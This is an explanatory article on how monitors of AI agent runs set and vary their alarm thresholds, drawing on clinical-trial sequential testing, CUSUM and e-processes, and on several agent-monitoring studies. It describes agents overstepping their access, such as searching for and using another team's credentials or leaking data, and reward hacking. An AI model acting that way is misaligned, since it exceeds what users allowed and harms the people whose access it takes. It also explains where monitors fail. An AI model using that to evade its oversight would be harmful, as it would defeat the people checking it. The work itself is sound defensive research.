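# Changing a monitor's alarm threshold over the course of an AI agent's run

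## What a monitor's threshold decides during an agent's run

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking repeated actions. For example, it might run a command, open a web page or move a robot arm, then observe the result and choose its next action. An action and its result make up a step, and the sequence of steps on one task is a run, or trajectory. Because a run can go wrong long before it ends, developers often attach a monitor, which is a program or second model that reads the run so far and outputs a score after each step. A higher score means the run looks more suspicious or more likely to fail. The monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a set value, called the threshold.

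The simplest design keeps one threshold for the whole run. But at step 300 the monitor has far more to read than at step 3, and stopping the agent discards far more work. These differences are reasons to consider changing the threshold during the run.

### An alarm in the middle of a run

In an invented run of 40 steps, a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing nightly job, and the monitor's threshold is 0.70. At first the agent reads logs and edits a script, with scores between 0.05 and 0.20. At step 9 it opens a configuration file that contains passwords, as the repair requires, and the score jumps to 0.55 before falling back. At step 24 a login fails, and the agent starts searching the machine for other credentials without asking, which raises the score to 0.64. At step 25 it tries a credential that belongs to another team. The score reaches 0.83, and the monitor raises an alarm.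 Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar real case, in which an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens.

A threshold of 0.50 would have caught the credential search at step 24, but only after a false alarm at step 9, when the agent opened a harmless file. A threshold of 0.90 would have caught nothing. A threshold that started at 0.70 and dropped to 0.60 after step 20 would have done best, but this is weak evidence for the rule because it's easy to choose one that works after seeing the run. If the agent had searched for credentials early and opened the harmless file late, a threshold that started low and then rose would have done best.

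Monitoring systems respond to alarms in different ways. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier checks risky kinds of action before they execute. It blocks a flagged action and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops the agent and calls a human. IT Brief UK reported that an earlier OpenAI system reviewed sessions after they had ended, gave each suspicious case a category and a severity level, and passed it to human reviewers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a chain that runs from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, through a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation to a human response. Depending on the response, a false alarm can use some computing time on a second check, or end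 the run and lose all the agent's work.

### Scores, thresholds and separation

A benign run is one without the misconduct or failure that the monitor looks for. The detection rate, also called power or recall, is the share of bad runs that raise an alarm. Detection delay is the number of steps between the moment a run goes wrong and the alarm. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) gives two examples. In one, an agent changing browser settings departs from its task at step 5 and the monitor raises an alarm at that step, so the delay is zero. In the other, an agent finishes adjusting a volume slider at step 4 but continues with plausible, unneeded actions. No single action is suspicious enough to raise an alarm on its own, but the weak signals add up and the monitor raises one at step 6.

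Separation is how well the scores rank bad runs above benign ones, whatever the threshold. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one bad run and one benign run at random, and AUROC is the chance that the bad one has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(S_bad > S_benign) + ½ P(S_bad = S_benign)

An AUROC of 0.5 means the monitor ranks runs no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. Adding 0.2 to every score doesn't change AUROC, but it can make a monitor that rarely raised alarms raise them constantly. If the 0.2 is added only in the second half of each run, in bad and benign runs alike, the monitor still ranks runs as well as before at any given step, but a fixed threshold produces more false alarms late in the run. Raising the threshold by 0.2 at the halfway point fully corrects this.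 If the scores instead stop separating bad runs from benign ones in the second half, no change to the threshold can restore that separation.

### Task failure and misconduct

A "bad" run can mean a task failure or misconduct. In a task failure, the agent does not achieve what the user asked, such as when it returns a wrong answer or a robot drops the cup. In misconduct, the agent does something it had no permission to do, whether or not the task succeeds. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for tasks that an agent completes by way of violations. Reward hacking, in which an agent earns a good result by cheating on how its work is scored, is another form of misconduct that can look like success. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect it in real time.

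*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a borderline case. It contains 596 runs, averaging 24 steps, in which nobody attacks the agent. It counts a mistake, such as sending money without confirming the recipient, as a safety matter if it could do serious or irreversible harm, and leaves out ordinary functional bugs.

The distinction matters for thresholds because a monitor learns from the labels on past runs. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a failure monitor on 7,636 steps, each labelled by whether its run succeeded. Under such labels, the invented agent above counts as a success if the borrowed credential gets the nightly job working. Timing may differ too, since an agent can drift towards failure over dozens of steps, whereas leaking private data may take one action. Most of the available measurements concern task failure, so their findings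 about thresholds may not apply to misconduct.

### Why the time of an alarm matters

An alarm somewhere in a bad run is not necessarily a detection of what went wrong. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, built a benchmark around this point, and it concerns misconduct: coding agents that leak data, give themselves extra permissions or destroy files. Each bad run carries a label for the step s_r at which the agent first departs from its task. If s_d is the step of the first alarm, the early intervention rate is the share of detected bad runs in which

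s_r ≤ s_d ≤ s_r + k

with k set to 3 by default. An alarm before s_r earns no credit, because nothing had yet gone wrong. The intervention gap is the average of s_d − s_r over the detected runs, and a negative value means that the monitor tends to fire too soon.

Felicia and colleagues tested four monitors on 108 bad runs and 108 clean ones, built from types of incident that were not used to develop the monitors.

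| Monitor | Detection rate | Clean runs with an alarm | Early intervention rate | Intervention gap (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 pattern-matching rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 |
| 23 categories of behavioural constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 |
| Language-model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 |
| Pattern rules, with the judge for uncertain steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 |

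The pattern rules' detection rate looks respectable, but their timing was no better than chance, since an alarm at a random step of every run would have scored 0.24. The rules caught about 20% of all bad runs in time and the judge about 85%, calculated by multiplying the detection rate by the early intervention rate. The judge's average gap was −0.4 because a small group of alarms came about four steps too soon. In 93% of its detections, the alarm came at or after the departure, and the median gap was zero.

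Language models generated these runs to specification, at 3 to 20 steps each, so the figures may not hold for a session of several hundred steps. The experiment also didn't vary a threshold over time. StepShield's contribution is its measure, and the same idea applies to task failure. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) marks a key failure step in each failed run, which is the first critical error that the agent never corrects and that is associated with the final failure. Stopping a failed run counts as a detection only at or after that step, and stopping a successful run always counts as a false alarm.

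### One check and a hundred checks

The step false-alarm rate is the chance that one check of a benign run raises an alarm. The run false-alarm rate is the chance that a benign run raises at least one alarm before it ends; *E-valuator* (2025) defines it in this way and gives a procedure for controlling it. The two rates can be very far apart. If every check has the same step false-alarm rate α and the checks are independent, a run with K checks has the run false-alarm rate that *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) gives:

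1 − (1 − α)^K

At α = 1%, the run false-alarm rate is 9.6% for a 10-step run and 63% for a 100-step run. Keeping the rate for a 100-step run at 5% requires an α of about 0.05%, or one false alarm in roughly 2,000 checks. The same monitor can only reach that α with a higher threshold, at which it also misses more bad runs.

In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, its classifier blocked 0.4% of benign actions. If errors were independent, a session with 100 checked actions would have about a 33% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic considers the rate tolerable because a false block leads to only a single retry, but says it would be a serious problem for long tasks if each false block ended the session.

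Real checks are not independent, because consecutive scores come from nearly the same transcript. A benign run that looks odd at step 40 probably still looks odd at step 41. *CENTRY* (2026) proves, for one model of scores that depend on their predecessors, that the long-run share of steps with an alarm still equals the step false-alarm rate. But correlation changes how the alarms are distributed across runs. At α = 1%, a benign run of 100 steps contains one false alarm on average, however the scores are correlated. If false alarms come in bursts of five, a run contains 0.2 bursts on average, and roughly 18% of runs have a false alarm, compared with 63% under independence. In the extreme case, where 1% of benign runs alarm at every step and the rest never do, the run false-alarm rate is 1%. The formula therefore predicts a real monitor's run false-alarm rate poorly, and developers have to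 measure the rate on whole runs.

### Five things that change with the step number

A monitor may score a benign run higher as it gets longer, simply because a transcript with 200 steps contains more failed commands and odd detours than one with five.

A monitor's ability to separate safe from unsafe runs may also change, since it has little evidence early in a run. When Wang and colleagues cut unsafe runs off just after the first risky action, the best language model scored 64 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages how well a model identifies safe runs and unsafe runs. On complete runs, the best score was 80. The comparison is rough because half of the partial runs were unsafe, compared with three quarters of the complete ones.

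The chance that something has already gone wrong can only grow as a run continues, and the higher that chance, the stronger the grounds for an alarm at the same score. In StepShield, a bad run is equally likely to depart at any step from the second to the second-to-last, so a bad run of 20 steps has a 22% chance of having departed by step 5. Real agents may not spread their errors so evenly.

The harm from stopping an agent and the harm from missing misconduct also change during a run, though the evidence on stopping comes from monitoring for task failure. Vasudev and colleagues had a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 undo an agent's last action, or send it a warning, whenever failure looked likely. One model's success rate fell by 26 percentage points. On a set of multi-step questions, nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first two steps, when the agent would have succeeded at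 once if left alone. Vasudev and colleagues also tried six fixed thresholds with one of the models on these questions. The best reached 54% success, below the 57% that the agent achieved with no monitor. A rule that allowed interventions only after step 5, equivalent to an infinitely high threshold until then, did about as well as the best fixed threshold, at 53%. But missing real misconduct can do more harm early in a run, because an early alarm prevents more of what would have followed.

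Finally, the threshold can depend on how many checks the monitor has already made. Each check uses up part of the false alarms that a developer is willing to accept over the whole run, and the developer can divide them unevenly among the checks. With 100 checks, a false-alarm rate of 0.09% per check for the first 50 and 0.01% for the rest keeps the rate for the whole run at or below 5%, as does 0.05% on every check.

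A growing chance of trouble is a reason to lower the threshold late in the run, while rising benign scores are a reason to raise it.

### False alarms early, misses late?

A fixed threshold may cause false alarms early in a run, when the monitor has little context, and miss problems late in the run, when a long transcript buries the evidence. This depends on the monitor, and either part of the guess could be wrong.

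Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether misconduct is missed more often late in a session. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers approve or block an agent's commands, and in each session swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

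Wang and colleagues found that the language models they tested on partial runs tended to judge them "safe", which leads to misses early in a run. This is the opposite of the guess. Two specialised safety models in the same test tended to judge them "unsafe".

StepShield's pattern rules fired five steps too soon on average, but this does not show that false alarms are more likely early in a run. The benchmark records only the first alarm in each run, and first alarms bunch near the start even when the false-alarm rate is constant. If each step of a benign run has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, 41% of runs have their first alarm in steps 1 to 5 and only 24% in steps 6 to 10. On a larger set of runs, the judge's early intervention rate fell from 0.68 when the agent departed in the first quarter of the run to 0.49 when it departed in the last. This drop does not show that the judge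 misses more late departures, because the measure leaves out undetected runs. A late departure also leaves more harmless steps beforehand on which a false alarm can fire and forfeit the credit for early intervention. The judge raised alarms on 36% of clean runs in that set, so premature alarms could account for much of the drop.

A fair test has to separate these effects. To measure false alarms at a given step, it would take the benign runs that reached that step without an alarm and count how many trigger one there. To measure misses, it would group bad runs by the step at which they went wrong and compare how many the monitor catches in each group within the same number of steps after that.

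## Theory of repeated checks and accumulating false alarms

Statisticians studied repeated checks long before AI agents existed. In the Second World War, British inspectors tested a small sample from each batch of fuses and took more only when the first result was unclear. In *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, Armitage (2013) describes how he brought these methods from factories into medicine. Doctors running a trial want to stop as soon as one treatment proves better, but the more often they check the data, the more likely they are to mistake a chance difference for a real one. A monitor that checks an agent after every step has the same problem, since each check could raise a false alarm. The mathematics applies equally to task failure and misconduct, because it depends only on how scores are distributed in benign and bad runs.

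### Repeated tests on accumulating data

Suppose a trial compares two treatments that are equally good. After each new group of patients, a statistician computes a standardised difference Z, which has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 when the treatments are equal. In a single test at the 5% level, the statistician declares a difference if Z is above 1.96 or below -1.96. If the statistician repeats the test after every group and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is larger than 5%.

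Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how much repeated testing at the 5% level raises the chance of a false alarm. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the figures as 8% with two tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten, 37% with a hundred and 53% with a thousand. Ten independent tests would give 40%, and a hundred would give over 99%. The real figures are lower because each test includes all the earlier data, so consecutive tests mostly agree, as consecutive monitor scores do. But the chance of a false alarm keeps rising with more tests. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps looking at the p-value is certain to find a significant result eventually, even if there is nothing to find.

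### Dividing an error budget among the checks

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. To keep the overall error rate at or below α across K checks, the statistician runs each check at α/K. This works however the checks are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. With five checks and an overall error rate of 5%, each check runs at 1%, and Z has to pass 2.58.

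Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the checks overlap. Pocock (1977), in *Group sequential methods in design and analysis of clinical-trials*, worked out exact results for equal-sized groups of patients. For five looks, his constant bound on Z is 2.41, which corresponds to 1.58% per look. The relative difference between the methods grows with the number of looks: at twenty, Pocock's method allows 0.75% per look and Bonferroni 0.25%. The statistician has to fix the number of looks in advance.

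O'Brien and Fleming proposed a bound that starts very high and falls with each look. At look k of K, the bound is c√(K/k), where c is 2.04 for five looks. The bounds below come from DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim analysis*, and the percentages come from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*.

| Look | Pocock's bound on Z | Error rate of this look alone | O'Brien and Fleming's bound on Z | Error rate of this look alone |
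|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 1.58% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 2.41 | 1.58% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.58% | 2.63 | 0.85% |
| 4 | 2.41 | 1.58% | 2.28 | 2.28% |
| 5 | 2.41 | 1.58% | 2.04 | 4.17% |

Both rules have an overall error rate of 5%, but they can disagree about the same data. Pocock applied his bound to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other, which gives a Z of about 2.06. That would be significant in a single test. It falls short of Pocock's bound but just passes O'Brien and Fleming's, because their rule keeps most of the 5% chance of a false alarm for the end of the trial, which is when the evidence appeared here. The 5% rate is guaranteed only if the statistician picks the bound before seeing the data.

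The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, with 3,837 patients, used O'Brien and Fleming's bound partly because the first patients in a trial may not be typical and there may be few early deaths. At the sixth of seven planned looks, Z was 2.82, above the bound of 2.23, and the trial stopped almost a year early.

O'Brien and Fleming's bound falls from look to look when it is applied to Z, but it is constant when applied to the running sum of the group results. Z at look k is that sum divided by √k, so Z ≥ 2.04√(5/k) exactly when the sum is at least 2.04√5, or 4.56, whatever the value of k. Pocock's bound is constant on Z, so the equivalent bound on the sum rises from 2.41 at the first look to 5.39 at the fifth.

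The committee of the heart attack trial met by the calendar, so the equal-sized groups that the method assumes did not occur. This led Lan and DeMets to replace the fixed list of looks with a spending function α(t). It gives the share of runs of the trial, when the treatments are equal, that may have produced a false positive by the time a fraction t of the planned data is in. It starts at α(0) = 0 and ends at α(1) = α. At each look the statistician sets the bound so that the total chance of having crossed any bound so far equals α(t). Two common choices, for α = 5%, are

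O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)

Pocock type: α(t) = 0.05 · ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Halfway through the trial, the first has spent 0.6 of the 5 percentage points and the second 3.1.

A spending function doesn't require the number and timing of looks to be fixed in advance, but they shouldn't depend on the results. DeMets and Lan report that more than doubling the frequency of looks when a strong trend appears makes very little difference with these two functions, but that deliberately exploiting a badly chosen function can double the error rate. This matters for a monitor that checks more often after suspicious activity.

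By the 1980s Armitage did not try to apply a strict plan on most of the committees he served on, because it was hard to predict when they would look at the data. This is less of a problem for an agent monitor, since software can keep to a schedule exactly. A harder problem is that nobody knows in advance how long a run will be, so the fraction t has no definite value. A developer can instead divide the budget α over an endless series of steps, for example by allocating α/(k(k + 1)) to step k, which adds up to α. With α = 5%, that is 2.5% at step 1, 0.045% at step 10 and 0.0005% at step 100. If the score at each step of a benign run has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the thresholds at those steps are 1.96, 3.32 and 4.42. The threshold rises even if the agent and the quality of the monitor's evidence never change.

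### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Dividing an error budget limits false alarms but leaves open how best to combine the scores. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that combines them through the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed scores are in a bad run than in a benign one. If q(x) is the probability of score x in a bad run and p(x) its probability in a benign run, and the scores are independent, the ratio after t steps is

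r_t = [q(x₁)/p(x₁)] × [q(x₂)/p(x₂)] × … × [q(x_t)/p(x_t)]

The test has two constant bounds, A below 1 and B above 1. It classifies the run as bad as soon as r_t reaches B and as benign as soon as r_t falls to A. Until then, it keeps taking observations.

The bounds limit the chance of each error. Any sequence of scores that ends with r_t ≥ B is at least B times as probable in a bad run as in a benign one. Summing over all such sequences shows that the chance of reaching B in a benign run is at most 1/B times the chance in a bad run, and therefore at most 1/B. By the same argument, the chance of clearing a bad run is at most A.

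*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, covers a case where each observation multiplies or divides the ratio by the same fixed factor. If each check raises a small flag with probability 2/3 in a bad run and 1/3 in a benign run, that factor is 2, so a flag doubles r_t and a check without a flag halves it. With A = 1/32 and B = 32, the test stops when one kind of result outnumbers the other by five. It is wrong 3% of the time and needs 14 checks on average. A test with a fixed number of checks needs 23 to bring both error rates below 5%.

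Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that among all tests whose two error rates are no larger than those of Wald's test, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average, both when the run is benign and when it is bad. It is surprising that one test achieves both minimums, since saving time on bad runs might have required taking longer on benign ones.

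The theorem assumes that observations are independent draws from one of two fully specified distributions, and that the distribution stays the same throughout. Agent runs satisfy neither condition well, because an agent's next step depends on its earlier ones and a run often starts benign and goes wrong later. The theorem also assumes that the test can continue indefinitely at a constant cost per observation, whereas agent runs have deadlines and changing costs. Most monitors also lack the lower bound A, at which the test would classify a run as benign and stop. Without it, the test raises an alarm when r_t ≥ B and has a false-alarm probability of at most 1/B, but the optimality theorem no longer applies.

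### CUSUM and the time between false alarms

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method for processes that start out normal and change at an unknown time. It keeps a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the latest score, and k is an allowance set between the normal average score and the average after the change. The alarm sounds when C_t reaches a bound h.

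Suppose a monitor's scores average 0.20 in benign runs, and its CUSUM uses k = 0.30 and h = 0.60. An agent then drifts from its task, and its scores settle at 0.45. A threshold of 0.70 on single scores would never raise an alarm, but the CUSUM gains 0.15 at each step and reaches its bound, h, at the fourth. If a single harmless step scores 0.55 in a benign run, the sum rises by 0.25 and falls back to zero over the next three ordinary steps.

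CUSUM becomes a series of Wald's tests when each step adds the logarithm of q(x_t)/p(x_t). *Average run length to false alarm* defines the statistic as the largest likelihood ratio over all possible change times. The reset to zero discards evidence from before the change time that gives the largest ratio.

Because of that reset, an endless benign stream will eventually produce an unlucky streak long enough to reach h, so the chance of a false alarm over the whole stream is 100% for every h. Engineers therefore measure the average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. In *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, Pollak states the aim as making the detection delay as short as possible while keeping the average time to a false alarm above a chosen minimum.

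*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no rule achieves the shortest delay for every possible time of change. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971), Lorden therefore proposed simple rules and showed that they perform close to the best possible when false alarms are rare. He judged rules by their worst-case average delay, over both the time of the change and the observations before it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reports that CUSUM is exactly optimal under this criterion, but calls the criterion pessimistic.

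The average run length suits a factory line better than an agent with a task to finish. If independent tests each signal with probability 1/1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is 1,000 steps, and 9.5% of benign 100-step runs contain one. However, *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that the average alone allows false alarms to be concentrated at the start. A rule that fires at step 1 half of the time, and otherwise at step 1,999, has the same average but gives a false alarm in half of benign 100-step runs.

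The alternative is to limit the chance of a false alarm within a given number of steps. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) finds that the bound then depends on that number. For example, suppose scores are normally distributed with variance 1, their mean is 0 in benign runs and 1 after a change, and k = 0.5. By a standard approximation, keeping the chance of a false alarm at 5% per run requires an h of about 5.7 for 100-step runs and 8.0 for 1,000-step runs. A developer who expects longer runs therefore has to set a higher bound, even though it stays constant within each run.

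### Ville's inequality

An e-process gives a limit on false alarms that holds for runs of any length. It is a sequence of non-negative numbers E_t, computed from the scores so far, whose expected value in benign runs is at most 1 whenever one stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the scores. One can think of it as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the run is bad, at odds that are fair or worse if it is benign. The French mathematician Jean Ville published the basic result in 1939, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives its extension to e-processes. In benign runs,

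P(E_t ≥ 1/α at any step t) ≤ α

So a monitor that raises an alarm when the e-process reaches 1/α has a run false-alarm rate of at most α. With α = 5%, the threshold is 20 at every step.

The proof uses the value of E_t at the first step where it reaches 1/α, or at step n if that comes sooner. By definition, the expected value of E_t at this point is at most 1. E_t is at least 1/α in runs that raised an alarm and at least zero in the others, so its expected value is at least 1/α times the chance of an alarm by step n. That chance is therefore at most α. Since this is true for every n, it holds for the whole run.

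Wald's likelihood ratio is an e-process. In a benign run, the expected value of the next factor q(x)/p(x) is the sum over all x of p(x) · q(x)/p(x), which is the sum of q(x), or 1. Multiplying by this factor therefore leaves the expected value of the product unchanged. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) uses probabilities that depend on everything seen so far, so the steps need not be independent, provided the benign probabilities are correct. E-valuator applies the same rule to agent runs.

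The inequality limits false alarms but does not guarantee detection. For example, a process that equals 1 at every step satisfies the definition and never raises an alarm. For the likelihood ratio, Polson and colleagues show that the average time to an alarm in a bad run is about ln(1/α)/μ, where μ is the average gain in the log likelihood ratio per step. With the normal scores above, μ is 0.5, so the ratio takes about six steps to reach a threshold of 20, or a little more because it usually overshoots. If the means are half as far apart, it takes about 24 steps.

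The limit is also somewhat loose. The proof treats every alarm as if E_t equalled exactly 1/α and ignores the evidence left over in runs that end without an alarm. With the same normal scores, about 2.8% of endless benign runs would raise an alarm, compared with the permitted 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate a lower threshold that still keeps the rate at α, including one for a known maximum length, but the calculation requires knowing more about how the process behaves in benign runs.

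### When a constant bound is a moving one

Wald's test and the e-process rule keep one bound throughout, while the group-sequential methods often change theirs. A short calculation shows that much of this difference is a matter of scale. Let scores be independent and normal with variance 1, with mean 0 in benign runs and d in bad ones. Each score x then adds

ln[q(x)/p(x)] = dx − d²/2

to the log likelihood ratio. After t steps with an average score of x̄, the total is t(d·x̄ − d²/2). The alarm sounds when this total reaches ln(1/α), and dividing by d·t gives the condition on the average:

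x̄ ≥ d/2 + ln(1/α)/(d·t)

The right-hand side falls with every step, towards d/2. With d = 1 and α = 5%, the same rule looks like this on four scales:

| Step | Bound on the log likelihood ratio | Bound on the average score | Bound on the total score | Bound on Z (total ÷ √t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.50 | 3.5 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 5.5 | 2.46 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 0.65 | 13.0 | 2.91 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.53 | 53.0 | 5.30 |

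The bound is constant on the first scale, falls on the second, rises on the third, and falls and then rises on the fourth. Even Pocock's bound, which is constant on Z, falls from 2.41 at the first look to 1.08 at the fifth when converted to an average. It is therefore meaningless to argue about whether a threshold should move without saying what the monitor's number measures.

If a monitor outputs an accurate probability that the run is bad, its score already measures the strength of the evidence, regardless of the step. For example, if 1% of runs are bad, a likelihood ratio of 20 corresponds to a probability of 17% at both step 5 and step 100. A monitor whose score behaves more like an average level of suspicion needs a threshold that starts high and decreases over the run, because a high average over two steps is much weaker evidence than the same average over fifty.

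A monitor that scores each step separately cannot reproduce the rule with any schedule of thresholds. At step 5, the total must reach 5.5 to raise an alarm. If the first four scores add up to zero, the fifth must be at least 5.5, but if they average 1, it only needs to be 1.5. The right threshold for the latest score depends on the earlier scores as well as the step number, so a threshold that changes only with the step number ignores part of the evidence.

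The formula also covers benign scores that rise as the transcript grows. If they rise by 0.02 per step, and bad runs still score 1 higher, the bound on the average score goes up by the average rise so far. This threshold falls from 3.52 at step 1 to about 0.86 near step 17 as evidence accumulates, then climbs to 1.54 at step 100 because the rising baseline outweighs the added evidence.

### Runs that go wrong halfway

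All of this assumes that a bad run is bad from its first step. If an agent behaves well for 50 steps, the log likelihood ratio in the example falls by 0.5 per step on average, to about −25. When the misconduct or failure starts, the ratio has to rise from there to 3.0, which takes about 56 steps.

CUSUM avoids this by resetting at zero. A weighted average of likelihood ratios falls between the two methods. It includes one ratio for each step at which the trouble could have started, with weights that add up to 1, and each ratio counts as 1 until its starting step is reached. Polson and colleagues show that averaging e-processes gives another e-process, so the threshold of 20 still works. In effect, the weights divide the error budget among the possible starting points. The table uses a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)) for a start at step k and ignores small corrections.

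| Rule, with d = 1 | Steps to detect trouble that starts after step 50 | False alarms in benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio from step 1, threshold 20 | 56 | At most 5% of runs of any length |
| Weighted average over starting points, threshold 20 | 22 | At most 5% of runs of any length |
| CUSUM with h = 5.7 | 11 | About 5% of 100-step runs |
| CUSUM with h = 3.0 | 6 | More than half of 100-step runs |

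The bottom row has the same numerical bound as the top one, since ln 20 is 3.0, but its false alarms come about once every 117 steps. The third row is probably the most useful to a developer who can cap run length, because a guarantee for endless runs doubles the delay here and has no benefit if no run exceeds 100 steps.

### Knowing what benign scores look like

These limits on false alarms depend on the benign distribution p being right, and developers can only estimate p from past runs. Suppose benign scores on a new type of task average 0.2, but the monitor still uses a p with mean 0. In the running example, the share of endless benign runs with a false alarm rises from about 2.8% to about 12%. If benign scores average 0.5, the log likelihood ratio no longer drifts downwards in benign runs, so a false alarm is certain in a long enough run.

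Treating dependent scores as independent causes a similar problem. If a monitor reads the same odd command twice and counts it as two pieces of evidence, it squares the likelihood ratio. An apparent ratio of 20 then corresponds to a true ratio of 4.5, and the guaranteed limit on false alarms rises from 5% to 22%.

A monitor could try to learn what is normal from the run it is watching. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) studies this kind of problem, in which neither the normal nor the changed distribution is known beforehand. In this setting, any rule that limits the chance of a false alarm over an endless stream has some chance of never detecting a change. For example, if an agent goes wrong at step 4, the monitor has only three normal steps to compare against, and the rest of the run looks like a run that was like that from the start.

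The proof's benign hypothesis also has to match what the developer means by benign. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, used e-processes to decide when a language model should stop reasoning about a mathematics problem, so their test concerns task success rather than misconduct. One of their signals was how long the model's provisional answer had stayed the same. At each stage, the process bets part of its wealth that the signal will be above its recent trend, and the model commits to its answer when the wealth reaches 1/α. Across three models and four problem sets, with at most half of the usual reasoning text, this method reached 57% accuracy, compared with 42% for a threshold on the same signal fitted to 50 past problems.

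The method needed no past problems because its benign hypothesis is only that the signal has no upward tendency. Ville's inequality limits how often the rule stops when that hypothesis is true. If a model settles increasingly firmly on a wrong answer, the signal does rise, so the inequality does not limit how often the rule commits to that answer.

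## Theory of the best threshold at each step

The rules in the previous section keep false alarms below a chosen rate. A developer can instead look for the threshold that minimizes the expected harm from false alarms and missed trouble. That threshold depends on how likely trouble is and how much harm each kind of error does. Both can change during a run, so the best threshold can too. The calculations apply to both task failure and misconduct, but the one test on language-model agents described below concerns task failure.

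### One decision at one step

Suppose a monitor sees one score x and has to decide at once whether to raise an alarm, with no later chance. Let π be the probability, before this score, that the run has gone wrong. As before, q(x) is the probability of the score in a bad run and p(x) its probability in a benign one. A false alarm costs C_F, a miss costs C_M and correct decisions cost nothing. Raising the alarm has the lower expected cost when

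π · q(x) · C_M > (1 − π) · p(x) · C_F

which is the same as saying that the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) exceeds

k = [(1 − π)/π] × [C_F/C_M]

So k is the prior odds against a problem, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. If 1% of runs have gone wrong and a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, k is 99 × 1/10, or 9.9.

To turn this into a threshold on the score, let scores be normal with variance 1, with mean μ in benign runs and μ + d in bad ones. The monitor should then raise an alarm when

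x > μ + d/2 + ln(k)/d

The table applies this formula with k = 9.9 at three points in an invented run.

| Point in the run | μ | d | Best threshold | Step false-alarm rate | Bad runs caught at that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Late, with better separation | 1 | 2 | 3.1 | 1.6% | 44% |
| Late, with weaker separation | 1 | 0.5 | 5.8 | Below 0.0001% | Below 0.001% |

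If the developer keeps the threshold at 2.8 throughout, the step false-alarm rate rises from 0.3% to 3.7% once the benign mean reaches 1. Raising the threshold by 1, to 3.8, would bring the rate back to 0.3%, but that is the best threshold only if d is still 1. With better separation, each alarm is more informative, so the best threshold allows more false alarms than at the start.

As a monitor becomes less informative, the best decision moves towards whatever the developer would do without it. With weak separation, the best threshold is so high that the monitor almost never raises an alarm, because one uninformative score can hardly ever outweigh prior odds of 99 to 1. If k is below 1, weak separation lowers the best threshold instead. For example, if 20% of runs have gone wrong, k is 0.4, and the same weak monitor should use a threshold of −0.6, at which 94% of benign runs would raise an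 alarm.

The same rule is simpler for a monitor that outputs an accurate probability. Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Optimal Stopping for Early Classification within Finite Horizons*, give the conversion, which for two classes is

P(bad | x) = 1 / (1 + [(1 − π)/π] ÷ [q(x)/p(x)])

At a likelihood ratio of 9.9 and prior odds of 99 to 1 against, the posterior probability is 1/11, or 9.1%. More generally, the one-step rule is to raise an alarm when this probability exceeds C_F/(C_F + C_M). This threshold is 9.1% in all three rows of the table, and it changes only if the relative costs do.

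### A rising chance that something has gone wrong

The hazard is the chance that a run that has been fine so far goes wrong at the next step. With a constant hazard h, the chance that something has gone wrong by step t is

1 − (1 − h)^t

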